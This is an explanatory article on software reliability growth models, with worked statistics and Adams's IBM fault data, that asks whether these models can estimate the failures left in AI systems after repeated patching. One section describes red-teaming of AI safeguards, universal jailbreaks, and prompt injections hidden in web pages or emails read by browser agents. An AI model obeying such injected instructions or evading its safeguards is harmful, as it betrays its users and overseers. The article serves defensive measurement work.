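# Software reliability growth models and the iterative patching of AI failures

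## Finding faults, fixing them and estimating what is left

A software reliability growth model is a statistical model that uses the times of a program's past failures, recorded while developers were fixing the defects behind them, to estimate how often the program will fail in future. Cusick (2019), in *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering*, dates the first model of software reliability to 1967, and researchers have since proposed many more. Nobody can test a program on every possible input, so a manager has to decide when to stop testing and release it. The models help with that decision by estimating roughly how often the program will still fail.

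AI companies now go through a similar cycle. Testers look for inputs that make a system misbehave, the company patches what they find, and the testers start again, often on a new system within months. A long record of such repairs looks like the kind of data used to fit a growth model.

### From a list of failures to an estimate

People use the word "bug" for both failures and faults. A failure is an event on a particular run in which the program does something it should not. A fault is the defect in the program that a programmer has to change to stop the failure coming back. One fault can cause thousands of failures, or none if no input ever reaches it.

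Testers run the program and record how long it works before it fails. Developers trace the failure to a fault and change the code. The testers then resume testing and record the time to the next failure. If the fixes help, the time between failures gets longer and the failure rate falls. Engineers call this reliability growth.

*Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) works through an example that measures the intervals between failures in processor time. The first failure came after 3 seconds, the second 30 seconds later, and the third after another 113. The ninety-eighth came 73 days and about 11 processor hours into testing, and the last two intervals were 1,261 and 1,800 seconds. Fitting a growth model requires little more than this list of intervals. The fit to the 98 failures gave an initial rate of about 13 failures per processor hour and a current rate of about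 0.85. The expected time to the next failure is the reciprocal of the current rate, or about 70 minutes of processor time. The fit also gave a total of 105 failures if testing continued indefinitely, seven more than had already occurred, and estimated that reaching the release target would take about five more processor hours of testing.

These figures came with confidence limits. Musa and Ackerman could say with 95% confidence that the current rate was no higher than 1.47 per hour. Such limits account for random variation within the chosen model, but not for the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

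### Constant rates and waiting times

Probability applies to software failures even though a conventional program that fails on an input will fail in the same circumstances every time until somebody removes the fault. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, accept that failures repeat in this way and explain that the uncertainty comes from not knowing which untried inputs would trigger a failure or which inputs the program will meet next.

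Engineers describe the inputs with an operational profile, the distribution of inputs that a system receives in real use. Lecture slides from Colorado State University (2020) reproduce one of Musa's examples, a telephone system. Voice calls make up 74% of operations, faxes 15% and the entry of new numbers 10%. One operation in a million is recovery from a failure.

Suppose a program handles 1,000 inputs an hour, drawn at random from its operational profile, and one input in 10,000 triggers a failure. The failure rate, meaning the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, is then 0.1 per hour, or one failure every ten hours on average. The waiting time follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of seeing no failure in the first *t* hours is e^(−0.1*t*), which is 90% for one hour, 37% for ten hours and 5% for thirty. After ten hours without a failure, the expected wait is still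 ten hours, because the inputs to come are just as likely to hit a fault as the earlier ones were.

So a single long gap is weak evidence that the software has improved. If the failure rate stays at 0.1 per hour, a gap of twenty hours or more will follow about one failure in seven, even if nobody has fixed anything. A growth model has to find a trend across many gaps. In the simplest models, such as the Jelinski–Moranda model of 1972, the rate stays constant between failures and drops each time a developer removes a fault.

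Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, points out that an attempted fix may fail, and that programmers commonly introduce new faults while attempting one. Even after a perfect fix, nobody knows how much reliability has improved, because nobody knows the fault's "size", which is the rate at which it was causing failures under a given pattern of use.

### Fault count and failure rate

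Because faults differ in size, the residual fault count does not determine the residual failure rate. The residual fault count is the number of faults still unfound, and the residual failure rate is the failure rate that remains after developers have patched the faults found so far. People often settle for the fault count when they want the failure rate.

In the telephone system, ten faults in the failure-recovery code can together spoil at most one operation in a million, because that code rarely runs. A single fault that garbles one fax in a thousand spoils 150 operations in a million. A team that fixed the ten faults but missed this one would barely reduce the failure rate.

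Real programs can be at least this lopsided. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites Adams's classic study of nine large IBM products. About a third of the faults observed there each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. Zhao says the calculation is only an illustration, but it is hard to dispute that removing one frequent fault can improve reliability more than removing many rare ones.

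Littlewood and Strigini doubt that statistical estimates of the number of remaining faults can be trusted. They add that even a trustworthy number would not give the reliability, because one would also need to know how often each fault causes failures. In Musa and Ackerman's example, the count of seven failures to come corresponds directly to the rate of 0.85 failures per hour because the fitted model treats all faults as equally likely to cause failures. Without that assumption, a program with similar intervals between failures could still contain hundreds of faults, most of them nearly harmless.

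### Assumptions that the models share

Growth models differ in their mathematics, but four assumptions run through most of them. Many also treat successive failures as independent of one another.

Testers must encounter failures in the way that users will, so Musa and Ackerman's procedure has them choose cases in proportion to the operational profile. People normally look for bugs differently. Zhao separates debug testing, which targets hard and suspicious cases so that developers can fix what breaks, from acceptance testing, which imitates use in order to measure reliability. He compares debug testing to a driving lesson and acceptance testing to a driving test. An instructor repeats the manoeuvres that the learner gets wrong, so the learner's error rate during the lesson is a poor guide to how they will drive afterwards. Testers can correct the measured failure rate only if they know how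 far the tests depart from normal use. In Musa and Ackerman's project, the testers limited repetition, so failures came twice as fast as the engineers expected in operation, and halving the measured rate corrected for this.

Reliability growth models must measure time by exposure, meaning how much opportunity the system has had to fail. Musa and Ackerman used processor time because software can fail only while it runs. Calendar time can mislead badly, since failures per week will fall if half the testers go on holiday. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) plots Californian records of disengagements, when self-driving cars left autonomous mode, first as running totals and then per 1,000 miles driven. Adjusting for mileage changes both the level and the trend. For an AI system under attack, a natural measure of exposure might be search effort, measured in the hours, queries or money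 that people spend looking for failures.

Reliability growth models depend on fixes working. Musa and Ackerman's models allow for some imperfect corrections, but Littlewood and Strigini describe growth models in general as sophisticated trend fitting, which will miss a short-term reversal such as a botched repair or a newly introduced fault. Where such a reversal would be intolerable, engineers may refuse to infer reliability from the trend at all. Littlewood and Strigini report that the UK nuclear industry treats any changed program as a new one, whose reliability engineers must demonstrate from scratch.

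The models also assume that the program stays the same apart from the fixes. Wood (1997), in *Software reliability growth models*, compared this assumption with practice at Tandem Computers and found that developers were adding new code during system testing. The total number of defects could therefore rise, but the models normally treat it as constant. How people use the program can also change, because they work differently once they have a new tool. For language models, Zhao would limit any claim about reliability to one version of the whole service, including its filters and system prompt (the standing instructions that the operator supplies).

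Ordinary software projects routinely violate these assumptions, yet the models are still in use. Littlewood judged in 1996 that engineers could usually get accurate figures from growth data when the reliability in question was modest, and could check whether the figures for a particular program deserved confidence. The assumptions do not have to hold exactly, but it matters how badly they fail and whether anyone would notice.

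### The same loop in AI development

Developers train AI models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with biological weapons, and add further safeguards. A jailbreak is an input or strategy that makes a model give output its safeguards should block. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses "universal jailbreak" for an attack that works across a range of malicious requests. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* contrasts this with a one-off lapse and likens it to a recipe that a user can follow repeatedly.

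A patch is any change meant to stop a known failure. It may be further training, a filter rule, a restriction on access, or a new or retrained classifier (a separate model that screens inputs or outputs). Patching requires control of the system. As AISI notes, developers cannot patch open-weight models, whose files users hold and run themselves.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a repeated cycle of finding and fixing faults. From May 2025, through the release of two products that summer, UK AISI red-teamed OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse by playing the attacker. Its staff probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they probed it again, with the two teams meeting roughly every week. UK AISI filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports, of which some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to further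 training of classifiers.

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI has since automated part of the search. The attacks hide instructions in the web pages or emails that an AI agent reads while operating a browser. OpenAI trained a second AI model to invent such attacks, then retrained the agent against the ones that succeeded. The company calls this a "discovery-to-fix loop" but says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that a system has a fixed number of faults that will eventually run out.

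Officials have noticed the resemblance to ordinary debugging. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, produced with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers how to adapt the disclosure of software vulnerabilities to AI safeguards. A growth modeller could easily go on to infer that there must be less left to find, because attackers now need longer to break these systems. AISI's experts took ten minutes with one leading system and over seven hours with another released six months later. OpenAI reasons partly along these lines in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra. It bases its claim that Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor on offline tests and on a programme of finding and fixing jailbreaks, and it retests the new model against jailbreaks from earlier periods.

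Researchers have already fitted growth models to a small AI system. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes a 2025 experiment in which Faddi and colleagues attacked an image classifier with deliberately distorted pictures, retrained it and recorded its mistakes. The models tracked the discovery of defects better when they included variables such as the mix of attacks. However, the classifier's accuracy could fall and recover during retraining. The experimenters also designed the attacks and set their strength, which nobody can do for the attacks that people make on a public chatbot.

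A failure rate also depends on the kind of use it describes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult test prompts do not represent average traffic. To estimate failures in ordinary use, OpenAI had the new model write a new final reply to past conversations and graded the results. It forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would violate its harassment policy. This is a failure rate in the classical sense, based on an operational profile, but it does not indicate how long a determined attacker would need to find a universal jailbreak. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between reliability and security, noting that security analysis, unlike reliability analysis, requires an adversary.

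The question is whether the public record of AI failures found and patched over successive releases is enough to estimate the remaining failure rate, either per conversation for ordinary users or per hour of search for attackers.

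## The Jelinski–Moranda model: equal faults and a finite supply

Zygmunt Jelinski and Paul Moranda, of the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas, published one of the earliest growth models in 1972. It is still a good one to learn from, because estimating the remaining faults from the times between failures takes only half a page of arithmetic. Its central idea is that the failure rate is proportional to the number of faults left. In *A Survey of Software Reliability Models*, Pai (2002) finds the same idea in almost all the basic growth models, apart from those that begin with a prior opinion about the program, so problems with this model are likely to affect others too.

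### A rate that falls in equal steps

In the Jelinski–Moranda model, a program starts with *N* faults, each of which independently causes failures at the same rate, φ per hour. When a fault first causes a failure, a programmer removes it at once, completely, and without adding a new one.

The failure rate is therefore *N*φ at the start, (*N* − 1)φ after the first repair, and so on down. Before the *i*-th failure it is

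λᵢ = φ(*N* − *i* + 1).

With ten faults that each contribute 0.05 failures per hour, the first failure takes two hours on average, and the tenth comes an average of twenty hours after the ninth. Each gap between failures follows an exponential distribution with its own rate.

Testers know the gaps *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ but not *N* or φ. The usual way to estimate them is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the pair of values that would have made the observed gaps most probable. The likelihood multiplies together one exponential density per gap:

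*L*(*N*, φ) = ∏ φ(*N* − *i* + 1) exp[−φ(*N* − *i* + 1)*t*ᵢ], for *i* = 1 to *n*.

For any given *N*, the best φ is the number of failures divided by Σ(*N* − *i* + 1)*t*ᵢ, the total hours that undiscovered faults spent exposed to testing. Substituting this value leaves one equation in *N*, which Spreij (1985), in *Parameter Estimation for a Specific Software Reliability Model*, writes as

Σ 1/(*N* − *i* + 1) = *n*/(*N* − ζ), where ζ = Σ(*i* − 1)*t*ᵢ / Σ*t*ᵢ.

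The quantity ζ is the number of faults already removed, averaged over the duration of the test. It is high when the later gaps between failures are long, because the program then ran for most of the test with many faults already removed.

A finite solution exists only if ζ is greater than (*n* − 1)/2, the value it would have if all the gaps were equal. Littlewood and Verrall (1981) gave this condition in *Likelihood Function of a Debugging Model for Computer Software Reliability*. It holds when the best-fitting straight line through the gaps, plotted in order, slopes upwards. If the line is flat or slopes down, the likelihood keeps rising as *N* grows and φ shrinks, with *N*φ approaching *n*/Σ*t*ᵢ. Abdel-Ghaly (1986), in *Analysis of Predictive Quality of Software Reliability Models*, interprets an infinite estimate of *N* as a sign that the repairs have had no effect, as far as the model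 can show. Littlewood and Sofer say in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model* that users can easily mistake an infinite estimate for a computer routine's failure to converge.

### Five failures

Suppose the first five gaps are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11 hours, 25 hours in all. Then

ζ = (0×1 + 1×2 + 2×4 + 3×7 + 4×11)/25 = 75/25 = 3.

This exceeds (5 − 1)/2 = 2, so the estimate is finite. For any trial value of *N*, the best φ is 5/[25(*N* − 3)], or 0.2/(*N* − 3). The likelihood is then proportional to *N*(*N* − 1)(*N* − 2)(*N* − 3)(*N* − 4) × φ⁵. This product is 120 × 0.1⁵ = 0.00120 for *N* = 5 and 720 × 0.0667⁵ = 0.00095 for *N* = 6, and it approaches 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 as *N* grows.

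| Faults at the start | Best φ (per hour) | Likelihood relative to *N* = 5 | Failure rate after the fifth repair (per hour) | Expected wait (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 0 | no more failures |
| 6 | 0.067 | 0.79 | 0.067 | 15 |
| 7 | 0.050 | 0.66 | 0.100 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.48 | 0.143 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.35 | 0.176 | 5.7 |
| unlimited | near 0 | 0.27 | 0.200 | 5 |

The best estimate is *N* = 5. The equation's solution is about 4.6, but *N* can't be less than the five faults already found. On this estimate, the program has no faults left. Yet the same gaps are only 3.75 times as likely with five faults as with an unlimited supply, in which case the next failure would be expected in about five hours. If a sixth failure arrives five hours later, the best estimate rises to seven.

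Spreij also derived the exact distribution of ζ, which gives an upper confidence limit for *N*. For these five gaps the limit is 34 faults at 95% confidence, but there is no limit at 96%. He warns about this sensitivity, which appears whenever the data only just rule out an infinite *N*.

Another program has gaps of 4, 1, 7, 2 and 1 hours, 15 hours in all, so ζ = (0 + 1 + 14 + 6 + 4)/15 = 1.67, which is below 2. The likelihood is 0.0012 at *N* = 5 and 0.0031 at *N* = 10, and it keeps rising towards (1/3)⁵ = 0.0041 as *N* increases. The best estimate is therefore an infinite number of faults and a constant rate of one failure every three hours.

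### Guessing the size of a sample from its smallest members

Joe and Reid (1985), in *On the Software Reliability Models of Jelinski-Moranda and Littlewood*, restated the model in terms of failure times measured from the start of testing. Each of the *N* faults has a discovery time drawn independently from an exponential distribution with rate φ. Testers see only the earliest *n* of these times. Statisticians call such sorted values order statistics.

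The two descriptions are equivalent. While *k* faults remain, the time to the next failure is the shortest of *k* independent exponential waits, each with rate φ, so it is exponential with rate *k*φ. Because exponential waits are memoryless, the same calculation applies after each failure with one fault fewer.

This form makes it easier to see why *N* is hard to estimate. The testers must estimate the size of a sample after seeing only its smallest members, and the first five discovery times out of 50 can look like the first five out of 5,000 if the faults in the larger set are proportionately smaller. Finkelstein, Tucker and Veeh, in *Confidence Intervals for N in the Exponential Order Statistics Problem*, compare the task to estimating how many mines a team missed after it removed 112 from a minefield. Joe and Reid discuss both the maximum likelihood estimate of *N* and an improved one.

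Finkelstein and colleagues consider a test of fixed length *T* that finds *r* faults, at times that sum to *S*. If *S* is at least *T*(*r* + 1)/2, which happens when the average failure time is somewhat later than the middle of the test, there is no finite estimate of the total number of faults. If *S* is small enough, the best estimate is *r*, the number already found. Ordinary chance variation in the failure times can move the result from one extreme to the other.

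The second program above failed at 4, 5, 12, 14 and 15 hours, so *S* is 50. At the fifth failure, this exceeds the threshold *T*(*r* + 1)/2, which is 45, so the estimate is infinite. If the testers continue for seven more hours without a failure, the threshold rises to 66 and the best estimate of *N* drops to five, with no faults left. But even if the failure rate had stayed at one every three hours, there would have been about a 10% chance of seven hours without a failure.

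Finkelstein and colleagues prove that the estimate reaches the true *N* if testing goes on long enough, but this helps little because the testers will have found every fault by then.

### The Goel–Okumoto model

Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, described the same kind of debugging with a Poisson process, in which failures arrive at random at a rate that depends only on the time. The expected number of failures by time *t* is

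*m*(*t*) = *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*)).

Here *a* is the expected number of failures if testing never stopped, and *b* corresponds to φ. The failure rate is *ab*e^(−*bt*), which equals *b* times the expected number of failures still to come. Musa and Ackerman's fit follows this pattern, with a fifteenth of the expected failures still to come and the failure rate down to about a fifteenth of its initial value.

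The Jelinski–Moranda model has the same average curve as the Goel–Okumoto model, with *N* in place of *a*, but the two models vary differently around that average. *N* is a fixed number of faults, whereas *a* is the expected number of failures, so a program with *a* = 10 might produce seven failures or thirteen. Barendregt and van Pul (1995) also explain in *On the estimation of the parameters for the Littlewood model* that the Goel–Okumoto failure rate does not depend on the debugging.

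If a program has ten faults and testers find each at a rate of 0.1 per hour, they will have found about 6.3 on average after ten hours. The Jelinski–Moranda failure rate at that point is 0.2 per hour if they have found eight faults, because two remain, and 0.6 if they have found only four. The Goel–Okumoto rate is 0.37 in both cases.

Abdel-Ghaly sets out a version of the Jelinski–Moranda model in which φ is known but *N* is uncertain and follows a Poisson distribution. The expected number of remaining faults then depends on how long testing has lasted, not on how many have already been found. This makes more sense as a description of our uncertainty about *N* than of the program itself, since it seems odd that a program should improve with time whether or not anyone has repaired it. The data cannot show which interpretation is right, because a program has only one failure history, and Lyu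 (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, cites a proof by Miller that a single history cannot distinguish between models of these types.

The parameters of the Poisson form are also difficult to estimate. *On the Maximum Likelihood Estimates for the Goel-Okumoto Software Reliability Model* (2001) proves that the estimates do not converge to the true values even if testing continues forever. For example, if *a* is 100, the total number of failures will usually be between 80 and 120. Once they have all happened, further testing gives no more information about the value of *a*.

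### Estimates on real programs

Spreij fitted the Jelinski–Moranda model to failures from an automation project at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR. After 10 failures the estimate of *N* was 123. After 14 it was 16, after 20 it was 111, and after 30 it was 39. After 34 it was 38, implying that four faults remained, but six more failures followed and the estimate rose to 47.

Some of this instability would occur even if every assumption held. Early in the testing of a large program, a few repairs hardly change the failure rate, so the gaps between failures are about as likely to shrink as to grow. Spreij shows that the estimate of *N* is then infinite about half the time.

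Littlewood and Sofer found worse estimates when they analysed data that Musa had collected under controlled conditions. For Musa's System 3, the model's estimate of the total number of faults was 55 after 11 failures, infinite after 12, 22 after 13 and 15 after 14. From the twenty-fifth failure to the thirty-eighth, the last they list, the estimate equalled the number of faults already found. Each of those fourteen estimates implied that no faults remained, and at least thirteen were wrong, because another failure followed. For another program, System 5, the estimate stayed infinite for the first 150 failures.

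They explain the difficulty with a graph of the failure rate against the number of repairs. The model is a straight line that starts at *N*φ on the vertical axis and slopes down to meet the horizontal axis at *N*. The data lie towards the left, so they determine the starting height fairly well. Finding *N* requires extending the line far beyond the data, where a small error in the slope causes a large error in *N*. In the first worked example, the initial rate ranges only from 0.5 per hour when *N* is five to 0.2 when *N* is unlimited.

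Littlewood and Sofer therefore rewrote the model in terms of the initial rate and φ, and used Bayesian methods, which give a probability for each possible value instead of a single best estimate. After the twenty-fifth failure of System 3, the new version gave a 32% probability that the program was perfect, a clear improvement. It predicted better than the original on every data set they tried, but was still usually too optimistic. After the thirty-first failure it gave a 62% probability of perfection, and the program failed again within ten minutes of running.

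A better estimator may not exist. The Bell Labs memorandum *Estimating the number of faults in a software program* (1987) compares three methods of estimating *N*, one of them Bayesian. It concludes, without proof, that failure or bias is probably inherent in the exponential model.

### Which way the assumptions push the estimate

Jelinski and Moranda limited the model to programs of fixed size. In *Metrics of Software Quality* (1980) they wrote that nobody could legitimately apply it to unfinished software, and that people who had tried to do so while the failure rate was still rising had failed. New code brings new faults and shortens the time between failures, which makes the estimate of *N* too high or infinite. An estimate made just before the new code arrives will be too low, because it leaves out the faults in that code.

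Jelinski and Moranda proposed two variants for growing programs. The first multiplies the failure rate by the fraction of the program that is complete, so it requires knowing the final size in advance. The second replaces *N* with the number of instructions written so far, multiplied by a constant number of faults per instruction. The instruction count has no obvious counterpart when a developer retrains a neural network, because retraining can change the network's behavior considerably without making it larger.

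If testers count every failure, the model can still estimate the failure rate roughly correctly when some repairs fail. For example, if half of all repairs fail at random, ten faults will behave on average like twenty faults of half the size. The estimate of *N* will be about twice the true number of faults, but the estimated failure rate will be roughly right. If testers instead discard repeat failures as duplicates, they treat a fault as gone while it is still causing failures, and their estimate of the current rate is too low. For AI models, people dispute what counts as a fault, so it may be unclear which failures are repeats.

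Some evidence supports the independence assumption. Lyu reports that Musa found no significant correlations in failure data from 15 projects. Littlewood and Sofer did see some signs of correlation in Musa's published data, and wondered whether poor repairs had caused runs of short gaps between failures. If failures do cluster, a burst at the start of testing makes the later gaps look long by comparison and lowers the estimate of *N*, while a burst at the end raises it, possibly to infinity. One fault can also block access to code that contains others, and the estimate will be too low until somebody removes that fault.

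The assumption that all faults are equal in size, meaning that each adds the same amount to the failure rate, does the most harm, and it consistently makes predictions too optimistic. As Lyu points out, faults can be equal even if users run some parts of the program more often than others, because a fault in rarely used code can match one in popular code if more of the inputs that reach it trigger a failure. But real faults differ in size, as they did in the IBM products that Adams studied, and testing tends to uncover the large ones first. Early repairs therefore reduce the failure rate by more than later ones do. Littlewood and Sofer argue that fitting a straight line to this flattening curve makes the current rate look lower than it is. They found over-optimistic predictions in almost every data set they analysed.

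A program might have two faults that each cause one failure an hour and a hundred that each cause one failure every thousand hours. Testers would typically find the two frequent faults within an hour or two and then wait about ten hours for the first rare one. If the gaps are 0.5, 1 and 10 hours, ζ is 1.83 and the best estimate of *N* is three. The estimated failure rate is then zero, although the program still contains 99 faults and will fail about once every ten hours.

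Littlewood's later model gives each fault its own size. Barendregt and van Pul show that it becomes the Jelinski–Moranda model as the variation in size approaches zero.

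## Littlewood's models: faults of unequal size

Bev Littlewood, a statistician at City University in London, objected to the assumption that all faults are the same size, because testers tend to find the large ones first. *Stochastic Reliability-Growth* (Littlewood, 1981) proposed a model in which early fixes improve a program more than later ones.

Some evidence already supported Littlewood. *Software reliability* describes an experiment that repeatedly tested software with independently generated inputs, which gave good estimates of how often each error caused a failure. The rates varied so widely that the experimenters thought many of the popular models invalid. Littlewood and Sofer found a less direct sign in Musa's data. In the Jelinski–Moranda model, a program has one initial failure rate, *N*φ, so estimates of it should stay around the same value as more failures are observed. In all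 of Musa's data sets that they analysed, the estimates drifted downwards. Repeatedly fitting a straight line to a curve that flattens out would produce this drift, and Littlewood and Sofer knew of no other explanation.

### A gamma distribution of sizes

Littlewood's 1981 model keeps the Jelinski–Moranda assumptions of *N* initial faults and perfect repair, but each fault has its own size φ, which nobody knows. Littlewood treats the sizes as independent draws from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for positive quantities, with density

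f(φ) = β^α φ^(α−1) e^(−βφ) / Γ(α).

Here Γ(α) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The average size is α/β, and α controls how uneven the sizes are. If α is large, nearly all faults are close to the average size, and if it is below one, most faults are tiny and a few large ones cause most of the failures.

A fault of size φ stays hidden through *t* hours of testing with probability e^(−φ*t*). By Bayes's rule, the distribution of sizes among the faults still hidden is the original density multiplied by this probability and rescaled:

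f(φ | hidden until *t*) ∝ φ^(α−1) e^(−βφ) × e^(−φ*t*) = φ^(α−1) e^(−(β+*t*)φ).

This is another gamma distribution, with the same α and with β + *t* in place of β. A fault that testers have not seen after *t* hours therefore has an expected size of α/(β + *t*). The average falls because testers have already found most of the large faults, although each remaining fault is the same size as before.

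Averaging e^(−φ*t*) over the original distribution gives the chance that a fault of unknown size is still hidden, which is [β/(β + *t*)]^α. If testers have removed *n* faults by time *t*, the program's current failure rate is

(*N* − *n*) × α/(β + *t*).

This estimate drops when a programmer removes a fault, as in the Jelinski–Moranda model. It also falls gradually while the program runs without failing, because each hour without a failure is further evidence that the remaining faults are small.

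### A hundred faults, equal and unequal

Suppose an uneven program has 100 faults with α = 0.5 and β = 100 hours, so their average size is 0.005 failures per hour. An even program has 100 faults of exactly that size. Both programs initially fail once every two hours.

After 900 hours, each fault in the uneven program has a probability of (100/1,000)^0.5, or 0.316, of still being hidden, so about 32 faults remain. Their average size is 0.5/1,000 = 0.0005 per hour, and together they cause about 0.016 failures per hour. In the even program, each fault survives with probability e^(−4.5), or 0.011, so about one fault remains and the expected failure rate is about 0.006 per hour.

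| Hours of testing | Uneven: faults left | Uneven: failures per hour | Even: faults left | Even: failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 71 | 0.18 | 61 | 0.30 |
| 300 | 50 | 0.063 | 22 | 0.11 |
| 900 | 32 | 0.016 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 9,900 | 10 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0 |

The uneven program improves faster at first. In the first hundred hours its testers find only 29 faults, compared with 39 in the even program, but its failure rate falls by almost two thirds because those 29 include most of the large faults. The even program catches up at around 570 hours and is then nearly free of faults, while the uneven one keeps failing occasionally for thousands of hours.

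At 900 hours the uneven program has 28 times as many faults as the even one but fails less than three times as often.

The value of a fix also falls steeply as testing continues. The first fault that testers find in the uneven program has an average size of 0.015 per hour, three times the average for all its faults, because testers are more likely to find large faults first. A fault found at 900 hours has an average size of 0.0015, so fixing it reduces the failure rate by a tenth as much as fixing the first.

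Abdel-Ghaly shows that the time to the next failure follows a Pareto distribution, which has a much longer tail than the exponential. If only two faults were left in the uneven program after 900 hours, there would be an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000 hours, but a 9% chance of none in the next 10,000. The mean wait would be infinite, because both faults might be extremely small.

This more realistic model has a third parameter to estimate. Barendregt and van Pul show that the likelihood can have more than one peak, so a numerical search may stop at the wrong one. In one of their data sets, the likelihood is highest at the edge of the permitted values, where the model reduces to Jelinski–Moranda with no faults left, although it has a lower peak elsewhere. Allowing for unequal faults therefore does not by itself prevent the false "perfect program" estimates. They also call Littlewood's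 way of assigning sizes rather ad hoc, but acknowledge that his model fitted some real data better than other models did.

### Adams's IBM data

The best-known measurements of fault size come from Edward Adams of IBM, who published them in 1984. He wanted to know whether customers should install fixes for problems they had not yet had. To answer this, he needed to know how often each fault would cause failures for them.

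*Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reports that Adams traced every failure report over several years for nine of IBM's most widely used products to its origin. To calculate failure rates, he also needed to know how much customers had used the software. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, a contributor to a system safety mailing list explains that IBM had this information because it charged customers by machine use. The contributor calls the data set tiny but one of the few of its kind open to the public.

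Adams modelled the problems as random events in execution time and sorted the faults into eight classes by how often a single user would meet them. Cobb and Mills give the percentage of each product's faults in each class, and use the averages to calculate each class's share of a typical user's failures.

| Years of running per failure | Share of faults | Share of a typical user's failures |
|---|---|---|
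| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A fault in the rarest class, which holds a third of the faults, causes a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. It could be seen much sooner because with 10,000 copies running, it would cause about two failures a year. The two rarest classes together make up 61.6% of the faults but cause only 2.9% of the failures, while the two most frequent classes make up 1.4% of the faults and cause more than half of the failures.

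The nine products were very different, including an operating system and a compiler, yet the share of faults in the rarest class ranged only from 31.2% to 34.3%. This range is so narrow that Adams's estimation method may have smoothed out some of the differences between products, but the faults would still have unequal rates after allowing for any plausible amount of smoothing. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive fixing comes from a small number of high-rate faults, found early in a product's life. Once a product had accumulated hundreds of months of use, he thought the typical user would do better to wait for a problem and then fix it.

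Adams's sizes do not look much like a gamma distribution, though. A gamma distribution with the same mean and variance would put about 80% of the faults in or below the rarest class, compared with a third in Adams's data. Real sizes may follow some other pattern, or a great many tiny faults may never have caused a failure and so never entered IBM's records. The table cannot show which explanation is right, because it covers only faults that somebody found.

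Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, connect Adams's finding with a case study of two releases of a large commercial system. Almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that later had almost no failures in use. Fenton and Neil attribute this to some modules having been tested more than others, though they had no records of testing effort to confirm it. A long list of repaired faults may therefore reflect thorough testing rather than a bad product.

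### When a fix makes things worse

In both the Jelinski–Moranda model and Littlewood's 1981 model, every fix works. Cobb and Mills, however, report that Adams traced most of the failures he examined to earlier attempts to fix something else. Linger, in *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software*, writes that the most virulent errors usually came from fixes to other errors. Cobb, Mills and Linger were promoting Cleanroom, a method in which developers check their code by logical argument instead of debugging it, so they had a reason to put the point strongly. In his own summary, Adams says only that fixes can cause additional problems.

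*A Bayesian Reliability Growth Model for Computer Software* (Littlewood and Verrall, 1973) had already allowed for bad fixes by treating the failure rate after each fix as random. Its model describes only the failure rate of the whole program and does not count faults.

Before the *i*-th failure the program fails at a constant rate Λᵢ, so the waiting time is exponential as usual. Λᵢ itself is drawn from a gamma distribution whose mean is α/ψ(*i*), where α now describes the rate of the whole program and not the size of one fault. The function ψ(*i*) carries the trend. A common choice is a straight line,

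ψ(*i*) = β₁ + β₂*i*.

If β₂ is positive, the rates tend to fall from one fix to the next. They need not fall every time, because each is a fresh draw. Averaging over the unknown rate gives the chance of running for *t* hours without a failure:

P(*Tᵢ* > *t*) = [ψ(*i*)/(ψ(*i*) + *t*)]^α.

For example, let α = 2 and ψ(*i*) = 10*i* hours. The average failure rate is 0.2 per hour before the first failure, 0.1 before the second and 0.02 before the tenth. The first fix halves the average rate, but it still has a 26% chance of making a particular program worse. The chance is 46% for the ninth fix, because the expected improvement is by then small compared with the random variation. After nine fixes, a developer could be confident that the program was better than at the start but would have almost no idea whether the latest fix had helped.

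If β₂ is negative, the model describes a program that is getting worse. Littlewood and Sofer recommend a model of this kind for data such as Musa's System 5, where the Jelinski–Moranda estimate of *N* stayed infinite for 150 failures.

But the model treats the harm from a bad fix as temporary. The next failure rate does not depend on the last one, so the effect of a bad fix disappears at the following failure, whereas a real new fault stays in the program until somebody finds it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, say that a fix with no effect is easy to model by adding one parameter for the probability that a fix fails. They thought a fix that introduces a new fault was much harder to model, and knew of no extensive study of it. They add that one cannot ignore such fixes in safety-critical work, because there is no limit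 to how much a bad fix can reduce a program's reliability.

### Models with no last fault

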